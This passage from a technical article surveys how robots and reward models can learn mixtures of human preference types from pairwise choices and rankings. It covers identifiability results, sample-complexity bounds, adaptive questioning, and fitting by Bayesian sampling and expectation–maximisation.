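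Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the difference with simulated users. They defined three personalities as weights on five traits, such as extraversion. Two were exact opposites, each with 30% of the users, and the third had the other 40%. Each user chose once, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three phrases. The researchers then inferred the types, trained a language model for each, and measured how often the best model for each personality preferred the right phrase.

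| Personality | Answers from pairs | Answers from threes | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the opposed two | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Second of the opposed two | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Accuracy for the opposed personalities improved, as the theory predicts, but remained far below the accuracy reached with known types and a large dataset. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than from identifiability.

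Chidambaram and colleagues also consider asking each person many pairwise questions, and conclude that the number per person must grow with the number of weights. This is true for learning an individual's weights, which could take a dozen or more different questions per person in the banana task. But two answers from each person can be enough to learn the distribution of weights in the population.

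### Ranking a fixed set of trajectories

These results depend on continuous features. Zhao and Xia prove that when each type can assign any reward to each trajectory in a fixed list, rankings of up to three trajectories, or choices from sets of up to three, are no longer enough to guarantee identification, even for a mixture of two types.

Choices from sets of two or three trajectories can't always identify a mixture of two types. For example, everyone might be indifferent between all the trajectories except one. These choices then show only how often the special trajectory wins against one alternative and how often it wins against two. That gives two equations, but the mixture has three unknowns: the special trajectory's reward for each type and the share of one type. Sets of four add the missing equation, which describes how often the special trajectory wins against three alternatives.

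Zhao and Xia show that four is indeed enough for two types, with no exceptional parameter values. The robot can collect rankings of four trajectories, or just the favourites from sets of two, three and four. Favourites are enough because they contain information about second place:

P(A first, B second among A, B, C, D) = P(B wins among B, C, D) − P(B wins among A, B, C, D)

If A is removed from a set of options, B wins the smaller set whenever it would have won the full set or come second to A. Subtracting the probability that B wins the full set from the probability that it wins the smaller one therefore gives the probability that A ranks first and B second.

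For more types, the main result comes from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. A mixture of M types is generically identifiable from full rankings of K items if K is at least 6 and

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and the exclamation mark means a factorial. The same paper proves that the mixture is not strictly identifiable if M ≥ (K + 1)/2.

| Trajectories in the ranking | Generically identifiable | Not strictly identifiable |
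|---|---|---|
| 6 | up to 2 types | 4 or more types |
| 8 | up to 6 types | 5 or more types |
| 10 | up to 24 types | 6 or more types |

With eight trajectories, mixtures of five or six types fall into both columns, because failures exist but have measure zero. With six trajectories, the columns do not overlap. The guarantee covers mixtures of two types, and neither theorem covers mixtures of three. For four or more types, failures are known to exist, and there is no proof that they are rare.

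The failures again come from types that are indifferent between all the items except one. In a ranking from such a type, only the position of that one item is informative, and with enough types, two different mixtures can produce the same distribution of positions.

Gormley and Murphy used rankings of five candidates in an Irish election to divide voters into four blocs. Five candidates are too few to identify four blocs in the strict sense, and the theorem on generic identifiability requires at least six. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* points out that a different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

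### Why three independent answers are enough for two types

The proof of the generic result treats one ranking as several linked answers. As Fang and colleagues explain, drawing a Plackett–Luce ranking is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel-distributed error to each reward and sorting the totals. The order within a group of trajectories depends only on the errors in that group, so the orders within non-overlapping groups are independent given the type.

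Six trajectories can be divided into three pairs, so a ranking of six contains three independent comparisons by the same type. There are eight possible combinations of answers. If type m prefers the first trajectory in the three pairs with probabilities aₘ, bₘ and cₘ, then

P(first trajectory preferred in all three pairs) = Σₘ αₘaₘbₘcₘ

and the other seven combinations have similar formulas. The eight probabilities sum to 1, which leaves seven equations. Two types have six answer rates and one free share, so there are also seven unknowns. With only two pairs there would be three equations for five unknowns.

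For larger K, the proof divides the trajectories into two groups of (K − 2)/2 and one group of two. The probabilities of all combinations of orders form a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, with one dimension per group. Each type contributes a product of three lists, which contain its probabilities for the possible orders within each group. A theorem by Allman and colleagues guarantees that the tensor can generically be broken down into M such products in only one way if

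min(M, n₁) + min(M, n₂) + min(M, n₃) ≥ 2M + 2

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of possible orders. The pair has two orders, so the condition holds as long as each larger group has at least M. A group of (K − 2)/2 trajectories has ((K − 2)/2)! orders, which is where the factorial comes from. An odd K leads to the same bound with rounding down.

The proof uses only part of the information in a ranking. It leaves out how trajectories in different groups compare and the constraints that the Plackett–Luce formula places on the probabilities within each list. The bound is therefore sufficient but may be far from necessary.

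### Extending the result to a larger set

A robot that always asked for a ranking of the same six trajectories would learn little about any others. Myers and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to questions that each show K trajectories from a larger set. Their corollary keeps the same bound on M.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two different sets of parameters gave the same probabilities for every possible question. They would have to differ either in a mixing weight or in how one of the types compares some pair of trajectories. On a question that contains this pair, two different sets of parameters would then give the same probabilities for rankings of K items, which the original theorem rules out in almost all cases.

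This argument has a gap, because the theorem identifies the types within each question but doesn't match them across questions. Suppose half the people prefer the top shelf and half the bottom, and half like fast movements and half slow ones. If the robot asks about shelf and speed in separate questions, it cannot tell whether the people who prefer the top shelf are also the ones who like fast movements. If the shares are unequal, the robot can use them to match the types, because a type with a 60% share has that share in every question. A question that varies both shelf and speed also solves the problem. The corollary therefore still holds generically, but a robot facing shares as close as 52% and 48% would need overlapping questions.

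Zhao and Xia's method for two types has the same weakness. It divides a long list of trajectories into groups of four that share one trajectory, which puts the rewards in all the groups on a common scale. But if the two types are equally common, one shared trajectory is not enough to match the types in one group to those in the next. Sharing two trajectories solves this if the types compare those two differently.

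The theorem holds for almost all freely chosen rewards, but rewards that are linear in a few features may all be exceptions. A question with six trajectories involves five reward differences per type. If there are only three features, the possible differences form a three-dimensional subspace of a five-dimensional space. This subspace has zero volume, so the theorem could fail at every point in it.

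This does not affect the robot tasks that Myers and colleagues studied. The lunar lander has eight features and the banana task has 13, so suitable questions can produce any five reward differences. For two types and rankings of six trajectories, we can also check the condition directly, whatever the number of features. It is enough that the two types choose the first trajectory at different rates in each of the three pairs. This happens for almost all weights if the trajectories in each pair have different features.

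The corollary also assumes that the answer probabilities are known for every possible question. But the algorithm of Myers and colleagues chooses its own questions, so unlimited answers would reveal the true parameters only if it keeps asking varied enough questions.

### Five types from rankings of six

Myers and colleagues also simulated five types with rankings of six trajectories and only three features. Their method clearly outperformed the alternatives, even though five types require rankings of eight trajectories under their bound, and strict identifiability is known to fail with six.

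The known failures require types that are indifferent between all the trajectories except one. The simulation drew its weights at random, so such a case was practically impossible. Linear rewards also simplify the problem by reducing the number of unknowns. Five types with three weights each and four free shares have 19 unknowns, while the rankings of a single set of six trajectories have 719 independent probabilities. If each trajectory could have any reward, the number of unknowns would have grown with the number of trajectories, and the simulation had 1,110.

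The theorem on three-way choices explains this more generally. With linear rewards and continuously varying features, choices of a favourite from three options are enough to identify any number of types, so more types do not require longer rankings. The simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions exactly because it used a finite set of trajectories, but its features were spread over many values. Myers and colleagues worry that rankings may take too long when M is large, because K must grow with it. For linear rewards, this concern probably comes more from their method of proof than from the problem itself.

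The simulation is still only weak evidence that the robot can recover five separate types. When Myers and colleagues fitted the same kind of data with three or seven types instead of five, the predictions were not significantly worse. They were significantly worse only with a single type, so the test shows that a mixture helps but doesn't show that the robot has found the correct mixture.

### What each kind of question asks of people

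In the user studies by Myers and colleagues, participants saw six videos at once and clicked on them in order of preference. They could undo a click or restart all the videos together. Each participant in the lunar lander study ranked 40 sets, or 240 videos. The studies measured how well the model predicted people's rankings, but not how long ranking took or how tiring it was, so the comparison below counts only videos and choices.

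| Question | Videos | Choices | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| The same pair twice | 2 | 2 | 2 bits |
| Favourite of three | 3 | 1 | 1.6 bits |
| Three separate pairs | 6 | 3 | 3 bits |
| Ranking of six | 6 | 5 | 9.5 bits |

Ranking six videos can provide three times as much information as comparing them in three pairs. But it requires people to keep six behaviours in mind, and the Plackett–Luce model assumes that they choose between the last two as carefully as they choose the first. If they lose interest halfway down, the model will underestimate how strongly they feel about the options at the bottom. Myers and colleagues suggest building the ranking from pairwise comparisons instead, but sorting six items this way can take ten comparisons.

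Separating the types does not require a full ranking. The proof for two types uses three comparisons from each ranking of six, and a robot could ask one person for those three directly. The same argument covers up to eight types with seven linked comparisons, which can be made among eight videos. Asking for comparisons separately works only if the robot can link the answers to the same person and that person's preferences do not change between answers. A ranking meets the first condition automatically and makes the second more likely, because the person gives the whole answer at once.

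## How many answers are needed

The results so far assume that the robot knows the exact probability of every answer, but a real robot has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of answers. If two populations answer almost identically, telling them apart can require data from thousands of people, even when the model is identifiable.

### Why small reward differences hide disagreement

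When a reward difference z is small, the logistic function is close to

σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48

As with the answer curve earlier, the first two terms depend only on the population's average reward difference, so disagreement first affects the pooled percentage in the third-order term. If half the people have a reward difference of μ + δ/2 and half have μ − δ/2, the pooled percentage is closer to 50% than that of a single type with difference μ, by about μδ²/64. If the two groups are exactly opposed, μ is 0 and so is this gap.

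Suppose half the people have a reward difference of 1 on a question and the other half have 0. Then 61.6% of answers favour the first option. If everyone had the average difference of 0.5, the figure would be 62.2%. A percentage p estimated from N independent answers has a standard error (its typical random error) of √(p(1 − p)/N), so it takes about 4,900 anonymous answers to reduce the standard error to the size of this gap.

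When answers are linked by person, the disagreement appears in a second-order statistic, the covariance between two answers by the same person. With answers scored +1 and −1, this covariance is 0.053 in the mixed population and 0 if there is only one type. Collecting two answers from each of about 310 people reduces its standard error to 0.053, equal to the covariance in the mixed population, and requires about 620 answers instead of 4,900.

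These figures illustrate only the order of magnitude. When the standard error equals the gap, a robot that picks the closer of the two explanations is still wrong about 31% of the time, and a conventional statistical test would need roughly eight times as many answers. The anonymous case also assumes that the robot already knows the average reward difference. Without that knowledge, 61.6% also fits a single type with a difference of 0.47.

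One question is not enough to identify the mixture, even with linked answers. A population in which 80% of people have a reward difference of 0.72 and 20% have −0.47 gives the same percentage and covariance, although that 20% prefers the other option.

The counts depend very strongly on how different the two trajectories are:

| Reward differences in the two halves | Anonymous answers | People giving two answers each |
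|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 275,000 | 4,300 |
| 0 and 1 | 4,900 | 310 |
| 0 and 2 | 130 | 35 |

To find the types, a robot should therefore show people clips that differ a lot. This conflicts with the best way to learn the average weights from anonymous answers, which is to compare nearly identical clips.

### A separate reward for every trajectory

Sample complexity theorems differ in what they assume about the data, so their rates cannot be compared directly. Several use no features and let each type assign any reward to each of n items.

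Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, assume that each person belongs to one of M types and compares a few pairs, drawn at random from a fixed list. Their algorithm calculates how often the same person gives each combination of answers to two or three different pairs. It arranges these figures in a matrix and a tensor, decomposes them to find each type's answer rates, and then converts the rates into rewards. The combinations of three require at least three comparisons from each person, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the method needs such sets of answers from the same person even with infinite data.

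The number of people required grows as M^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴, so doubling the number of items multiplies it by more than eight. The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The types' answer rates must be different enough that no type's pattern is a combination of the others'.
- The disagreement must be spread over many pairs, and M must be much smaller than n^(2/7), which is about 5 for the 351 trajectories of the banana task.
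- The list of pairs must connect all the items well.

The first condition rules out exactly opposed types. Their answer rates differ from 50% by the same amounts in opposite directions, so the matrix contains one pattern instead of two. Linked answers can identify opposed types, but this theorem doesn't give the number needed.

Oh and Shah also consider the case where each person answers fewer questions. In an example with two equally common types, dividing the number of comparisons per person by some factor multiplies the number of people in their bound by the same factor, so the total number of comparisons stays the same. By this measure, a robot in one home, with few people and many answers from each, is not at a disadvantage.

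*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) aims to learn the preferences of each known user as well as those of the types. Its algorithm sorts users into clusters, then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. Sorting on the raw answers works badly, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each user has compared only some of them. The algorithm instead sorts users by a "net-win" vector, which lists each item's wins minus its losses for that user. This preserves most of the distance between types while reducing the noise by a factor of about √n. With linear rewards, a natural equivalent would be to add up each user's feature differences, with the sign of each set by the answer.

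For n items and U users in M equally large types, with randomly generated rewards and randomly chosen pairs, the algorithm needs on the order of M × max(n, U) × log n × (log U)² comparisons per type. If there are about as many users as items, each user must make roughly M² comparisons, times logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues calculate that when only the types' rewards matter, their bound grows in proportion to n, while Oh and Shah's grows in proportion to n³.

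The constants are large, however. With two types and equal numbers of users and items, the condition in the theorem requires nearly 800 items, even if every user compares every pair. The algorithm may well work on smaller problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) counts queries instead of answers. It assumes two equally common types and an oracle that, for each query, gives the exact share of people who would choose a given item from a given set. Queries on sets of two and three items are then enough to recover both types, and the number of queries needed is proportional to the number of items, n. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) puts the number of queries at about 6n, or about 2,100 for 351 trajectories.

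Replacing the oracle with real people multiplies the number of answers needed. Tang shows that a relative error of ε in the rewards requires on the order of 1/ε² people to answer about each set. At 10% error, that suggests hundreds of thousands of answers in total, ignoring constant factors.

Tang also gives an algorithm for two types with unequal shares, provided the shares are known. It asks people to choose a favourite from all n items and from every set that leaves out one item, and it needs on the order of n³/ε² choices from each set. For six trajectories and 10% error, this is about 20,000 choices per set. With 351 videos, the sets would be too large for anyone to choose from sensibly. The guarantee also assumes that no single item is far more or less popular than the rest, and that mixtures of two types are identifiable for some fixed number of items. Zhao and Xia's result on sets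 of up to four items seems to establish the second assumption. Tang leaves open whether small sets would be enough with a reasonable number of answers, and how to estimate unknown shares efficiently.

### Linear rewards and many types

With linear rewards, the number of features, d, replaces the number of items. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023) analyses a noiseless version in which each type always chooses the option its weights favour. The answers are anonymous, and the feature differences are drawn from a normal distribution.

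Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of dM/ε² answers contain enough information to predict the pooled answers with error ε in this setting. Recovering the types is harder. The number of answers needed then also depends on the smallest mixing weight and on the separation Δ, which is the smallest distance between one type's weight vector and either another type's vector or the negative of that vector. This number grows only polynomially in d, M, 1/Δ, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest mixing weight.

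Even if the answers contain enough information, there may be no algorithm that can use it in a reasonable time. For equally common types, the best algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite, by Chen, De and Vijayaraghavan, need about d^(log M/Δ²) or (d/Δ)^M answers, whichever is smaller, with constants omitted from the exponents. This number is manageable for two types but grows faster than any polynomial as the number of types rises.

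Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no "statistical query" algorithm can do much better. Such an algorithm uses averages over the data, known only to limited accuracy, rather than individual answers. Many standard learning methods can take this form, but the result does not rule out a better algorithm of another kind.

Their proof arranges the types so that their disagreements cancel to a high order. In two dimensions, the weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle. This arrangement also hides types with logistic answers. For example, five equally common types could have evenly spaced weight vectors of length 2 and answer questions whose feature differences have length 1. On some questions one type prefers an option 88% of the time, yet the pooled answers stay within about 0.2 percentage points of 50% on every question. The first-order and third-order terms cancel, leaving only the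 fifth-order term. Even on the most revealing question, the robot needs about 49,000 anonymous answers before the standard error is as small as the deviation from 50%. If each person answers the same question twice, their two answers agree about 67% of the time, so the robot quickly learns that people disagree, but not which five types they belong to.

Learning many types can remain difficult even when people give more detailed answers. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Regressions with Nearly Optimal Complexity* (2018) considers numerical responses, as if each person gave an exact score instead of choosing between options. Its algorithm needs a number of responses that grows almost linearly with the number of features but exponentially with the number of types. The paper suggests that the exponential growth may be unavoidable, because Moitra and Valiant proved an exponential lower bound for a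 similar problem, learning mixtures of normal distributions.

### What drives the count

For a single linear reward function fitted to N comparisons, the error is roughly proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of features. The banana task has 13 features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists language models with 768 to 12,288. Fitting a mixture requires learning d weights for every type, but separating the types can be a smaller problem. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (2013) gives a method for finding the subspace that contains all the types' weight vectors. Once the robot knows this subspace, it can look for two types in two dimensions instead of 13.

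The distance between the types affects the number of answers needed more than the dimension does. The third-order gap and the covariance are both proportional to δ², where δ is the distance between the types on the question. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of these quantities, so halving δ while keeping the average fixed multiplies that number by about 16.

Rare types also take more people to detect. If only 5% of people have a reward difference of 1 and the rest have 0, detecting the covariance takes about 9,700 people instead of 310. The sample also needs a minimum number of people, however many questions each one answers, because a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a type with a 5% share.

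Collecting more answers from each person helps because the number of pairs of answers grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers from the same person form six pairs. In the example with reward differences of 0 and 1, about 60 people answering four times each (240 answers) provide as much evidence of disagreement as 310 people answering twice each (620 answers).

Even repeating a question a fixed number of times may not show which option has the higher average reward if nothing connects the answers to different questions. Let p be a person's probability of choosing the first option. Asking each person the same question k times reveals the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. The average reward difference is the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p. Aiyer and Shao use this to construct, for any k, two populations whose answers to k repeats follow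 the same distribution but whose average rewards favour opposite options. The possible error shrinks as k grows.

Finally, answers are less informative when the questions are too easy or too hard. Wu and colleagues assume that each reward is drawn at random from 0 to b, and the error bound in their theorem contains the factor (e^b + 1)²/(b e^b). This factor is about 40 when b is 0.1, 4.5 when b is 1.5 and 30 when b is 5. If all the rewards are close together, the answers are mostly noise. If they are far apart, people nearly always choose the same option, so the answers show which option they prefer but not by how much.

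### Sharing structure between types

Different types of people usually share some preferences. For example, both shelf users presumably want the robot not to drop the banana. A model that learns these shared preferences from everyone's answers has less to learn about each type.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of language models on people's comparisons. They describe each group's weights as a mixture of K traits that all groups share:

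ω_u = B w_u

Here B is a d × K matrix shared by everyone, and w_u lists group u's shares of the K traits. Rewards are assumed to be linear, the dataset fixed and group membership known, so the hard problem of finding the groups does not arise.

When each group has a separate reward model, the error bound is proportional to √(d/N_u), where N_u is the number of answers from group u. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for the shared model that is proportional to √(d/N), where N is the number of answers from all groups. For a group that supplied 500 of 10,000 answers, the shared model's bound is about 4.5 times smaller if the constants are similar.

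This bound seems too optimistic. A group that supplied no answers would get the same guarantee as the others, although the data would contain no information about its shares of the traits. The reduction in answers needed also depends on having more groups than traits. With two groups and two traits, B can contain each group's own weights, so the shared model allows the same reward functions as two separate models. With 50 groups, 13 features and three traits, separate models have 650 unknowns and the shared model has 139. Of these, 39 describe the traits and can be learned from everyone's answers, so only two unknowns per group must be learned from that group's own answers.

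Their full sample bound for a system that tries to serve the worst-off group is the larger of two quantities. The first grows as d/ε², where ε is the permitted loss in the worst-off group's regularised reward. The second grows as the inverse fourth power of a gap that measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the others, because the system must first identify that group.

The experiments used two simulated groups, so the reduction in unknowns cannot explain their results. Training one network on everyone's answers may have helped in some other way. On film reviews, when the minority supplied 1% of the data, the shared model averaged 0.687 for the minority, compared with 0.590 for separate models and 0.808 when the true rewards were known. On mathematics problems, the shared model did better than separate models for minorities of up to 10%, but worse at 15% (0.277 against 0.317)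 and 20% (0.270 against 0.296). Sharing seems most useful when a group has too few answers to support its own model.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation, fitted only to that user's comparisons. Separate penalties control the size of the two parts, so a user with few answers can stay close to the population. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) first trains a network on unlabelled robot trajectories, which require no answers, to predict how the robot's state changes at each step. It then freezes this network and uses people's comparisons only to fit a small additional model for each cluster of users. This reduces the number of answers needed only if the features that predict the robot's movement also describe what people care about.

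### Random questions and chosen questions

Most of these guarantees do not apply to a robot that chooses its questions based on earlier answers. Oh and Shah assume randomly selected pairs, as do Wu and colleagues. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume random features, and Mukherjee and colleagues assume a fixed dataset. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual statistical theory for comparisons implicitly treats the choice of items as independent of their rewards. One advantage of drawing questions at random is that the robot knows the exact distribution of the features, which *Provable Tensor Methods for Learning Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models* (2014) requires.

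The algorithms with an oracle do apply when the learner chooses the questions. For two equally common types and n items, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) prove that the number of questions about small sets must grow as n² if the list is fixed in advance, while an adaptive algorithm needs a number proportional to n. Suppose two of the items are special. In one population, the same half of the people like both of them more than the other items. In another, one half likes the first and the other half likes the second. Only a set containing both special items can distinguish these populations. A fixed list has to include nearly every pair in case it is the special one, while an adaptive algorithm can find the two items first and then ask about them together.

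Adaptive questions can help even when there is only one type. In *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026) use pairs to learn a single choice model accurately enough to predict choices from every possible set. Their adaptive algorithm uses a number of queries that grows as n log n, while any non-adaptive algorithm needs at least on the order of n² log n/ε². For mixtures, *Recovery of sparse linear classifiers from mixture of responses* (2020) studies questions designed by the learner when each type cares about only a few features.

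*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) guarantees that the probability that the fitted rewards are still seriously wrong falls exponentially with the number of rounds of data, even if each round depends on all earlier ones. This requires every seriously wrong reward function to predict the next answer worse than the true function does by at least a fixed margin γ, whatever the earlier answers were. A robot that stopped asking about speed, for example, could violate this condition. The constants are again very cautious. With two options, rewards between −2 and 2, and a margin of 0.1 in log-loss, the bound takes about 280,000 rounds to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7).

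None of these results directly covers the method of Myers and colleagues, which combines a mixture of linear rewards with rankings and adaptively chosen questions. Choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers can also bias some fitting methods. If a robot asks about speed only after a person chooses the top shelf, the answers about speed come mostly from one type of person, and an algorithm that treats them as a random sample will get the mixing weights wrong. Maximising the likelihood of each person's full set of answers avoids this bias, because the robot's choice of question depends only on answers that the likelihood already includes.

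## Fitting the mixture to answers

Fitting starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers for given reward weights and mixing weights. Its form depends on which answers share a type. Myers and colleagues treat every ranking as the work of a newly drawn type, so they multiply the mixture formula over the rankings x₁, x₂ and so on:

∏ₜ Σₘ αₘ P(xₜ | ωₘ)

If all of a user's answers come from one type, the product over that user's answers goes inside the sum:

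∏ᵤ Σₘ αₘ ∏ₜ P(xᵤₜ | ωₘ)

The first formula still works on linked answers, but it discards the information about who gave them. In the banana study, for example, all the rankings in a session came from two people.

With a single type and linear rewards, the log-likelihood has only one peak, so any method that keeps climbing will reach it. With a mixture, the log-likelihood can have several peaks, and the methods below differ mainly in how they deal with that.

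### Sampling many possible mixtures

Myers and colleagues use Bayesian sampling. The inputs are the rankings, the features of each trajectory, the number of types and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknowns before anyone answers. Their prior gives each reward weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and treats all sets of mixing weights that sum to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant factor. Computing that constant would require integrating over every unknown, and the banana task with two types has 27 unknowns.

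The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the integral because it uses only ratios of posterior values:

1. Start from some set of reward weights and mixing weights.
2. Propose a small random change. Myers and colleagues draw the changes in the reward weights from a normal distribution with a scale parameter of 0.15.
3. Divide the posterior at the new point by the posterior at the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
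4. Repeat.

After enough steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The output is a collection of complete mixtures, and the differences between them show how uncertain the robot still is.

The usual practice is to run one long chain, discard the beginning and keep a sample at regular intervals. Myers and colleagues instead run 100 chains of 200 steps each and keep only the last state of each chain. To show why, they use an example with two equally common types, each with a single weight, and two contradictory answers about a pair of trajectories whose features differ by 100. The best explanation is that one type has a positive weight and the other a negative one. Either type could have the positive weight, so the posterior has two peaks.

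The chain can get from one peak to the other only if both weights change sign. If only one does, both types favour the same trajectory and one of the two answers becomes almost impossible. For example, a step from weights of 0.2 and −0.1 to weights of 0.2 and 0.1 divides the likelihood by about 11,000, so the chain would accept it about once in 11,000 tries. Myers and colleagues compared one chain of 2,000 steps with 100 chains of 20 steps, and the short chains covered the two peaks far more evenly.

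In this demonstration, though, the two peaks are the same mixture with the types listed in a different order, so finding only one wouldn't change the robot's predictions. Missing a peak matters more when the peaks are different mixtures, as in the earlier example of even splits on shelf and on speed, where separate questions can't show which preferences go together. A single chain would probably settle on one pairing and make the robot overconfident in it. A set of chains would contain both pairings, so the robot could detect that it needed to ask more.

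If a short chain can't cross between peaks of the posterior, where it ends depends on where it started. One peak might hold 90% of the posterior probability but attract only half of the chains, so the samples would give it a weight of 50%. This error matters more as data accumulate, because every new answer tends to deepen the valleys between peaks.

Myers and colleagues tested their model on 100 simulated pairs of users who ranked 15 sets of six trajectories. The error in the mixture's weights fell with more rankings, while the median error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant. The error measure partly guarantees this result, because it sums the squared distances from the estimate to both users' true weights. A single estimate cannot bring that sum below half the squared distance between those two sets of weights.

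They also fitted a two-type mixture by maximum likelihood to 15 random rankings from real participants, and compared it with a crude single reward function made by adding up the features of everyone's favourite trajectories. On new rankings in the lunar lander task, the average log-probability was −5.91 for the mixture and −8.23 for the single function. In the banana task it was −4.70 and −5.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing evenly among the 720 possible orders would score −6.58. The mixture therefore did better than guessing in both tasks, but the single function did worse than guessing in the lunar lander task. A single Plackett–Luce model fitted to the same rankings would have been a fairer comparison.

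### Swapped labels

Swapped labels don't affect predictions, but they can make averages across samples misleading. In the earlier population, 60% of people have a weight of 2 on speed and 40% have −4. In a well-spread set of samples, the larger group is type 1 in half the samples and type 2 in the other half. The average weight is then (2 − 4)/2 = −1 for both types, and both average shares are 50%. These averages describe two identical types with a preference that nobody in the population has. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the prior treats all the types alike, so their exact posterior averages are identical whatever the data are.

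Myers and colleagues mention the posterior average as a possible estimate, but this average makes sense only once the labels match. A robot can instead average quantities that don't depend on the labels, such as the predicted probability of an answer, as Myers and colleagues do when they score new rankings. The robot can also use the single most likely mixture.

A third option is to relabel the samples before averaging. The Hungarian algorithm takes two lists of types and finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Myers and colleagues use it to compare learned weights with true ones, and it could also align every sample with a reference sample. But relabeling can't fix an average over samples that describe different mixtures. If half the samples pair the top shelf with fast movements and half pair it with slow ones, the average type favors the top shelf and has no preference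 about speed.

### Expectation–maximisation

Expectation–maximisation, or EM, looks for one good mixture rather than a collection. It takes the answers, the number of types and some starting values, and alternates between two steps. The assignment step calculates how likely each user u is to belong to each type m:

γᵤₘ = αₘLᵤₘ / Σₖ αₖLᵤₖ

Here Lᵤₘ is the joint probability of user u's answers under type m. The refitting step sets each mixing weight αₘ to the average of γᵤₘ over users, and each ωₘ to the value that maximises Σᵤ γᵤₘ log Lᵤₘ. For pairwise comparisons with linear rewards, the ωₘ update is logistic regression with each of user u's answers weighted by γᵤₘ.

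Suppose three people each compare four pairs of clips, and one clip in every pair is faster by 1 unit. The fit starts with two equally common types, whose weights on speed are 1 and −1. Type 1 chooses the faster clip 73% of the time, and type 2 chooses it 27% of the time. One of the three people, Ben, chose the faster clip three times out of four. His sequence of answers has a probability of 0.73³ × 0.27 = 0.105 under type 1 and 0.27³ × 0.73 = 0.014 under type 2, so he belongs to type 1 with probability 0.105/(0.105 + 0.014) = 0.88.

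| Person | Faster clip chosen | Probability of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 4 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 0.88 |
| Cem | 1 of 4 | 0.12 |

In the refitting step, type 1's share becomes (0.98 + 0.88 + 0.12)/3 = 0.66. Its rate of choosing the faster clip is a weighted average:

(0.98 × 4 + 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1) / (4 × 1.98) = 0.844

The weight that produces this rate is log(0.844/0.156) = 1.69. The same calculation for type 2 gives a rate of 0.322 and a weight of −0.75. The probability of all twelve answers has risen from 0.00052 to 0.00085. After further rounds, the weights settle at about 1.9 and −0.8, with 63% of people in type 1, and the probability of all twelve answers is 0.00087.

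Most published versions of EM for this problem deal with rankings of a fixed list of items. Fang and colleagues describe one by Gormley and Murphy whose refitting step is a weighted form of Zermelo's 1929 algorithm. Other versions replace the full likelihood in that step with something that takes less computation, such as matching averages or using only parts of each ranking.

If EM's steps are exact, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. But EM doesn't measure how uncertain the weights are, and it may stop at a poor solution.

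### Starting values and collapsing groups

The fit can get stuck at a poor solution if both types start with the same weight. In the example, if both start at 0, everyone belongs to each type with probability 0.5, and both types refit to a weight of 0.69. They remain identical in every later round, and the probability of the answers stays at 0.00048. The starting values therefore have to differ, and a designer will normally try several sets and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

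*Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) uses the data to choose a starting point for EM. It turns each ranking into a list of zeros and ones, one for every pair of items, and groups the rankings by spectral clustering, which first reduces the lists to a few informative dimensions. Within each group, it estimates how often each item beats each other item, then uses least squares to find the starting rewards that best match those rates. This suits people who rank the same items. When robot users have seen different clips, the clustering needs a summary that makes their answers comparable, such as the sums of signed feature differences suggested earlier.

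Small groups cause a different failure, especially in "hard" versions of EM, which assign each person entirely to the most likely type. Suppose Ana starts alone in type 1, with Ben and Cem in type 2. Ana always chose the faster clip, so the best-fitting weight on speed for type 1 is infinite. Under that weight, Ben's one choice of a slower clip has probability zero, so the algorithm can't move him to type 1. It stops with these groups, although putting Ana and Ben together would make the answers about a third more likely. A penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as a normal prior, keeps the weight finite.

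Little theory exists on when EM will succeed, even with good starting values. Fang and colleagues list efficient algorithms with proven convergence among the open problems for these mixtures.

### Grouping users with learned features

PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, modifies hard EM to protect small groups and doesn't need a designer to choose features. It trains a shared network on unlabelled trajectories, and this network converts each state and action into 128 numbers. Each group has its own small reward network, which turns those numbers into a reward for every time step.

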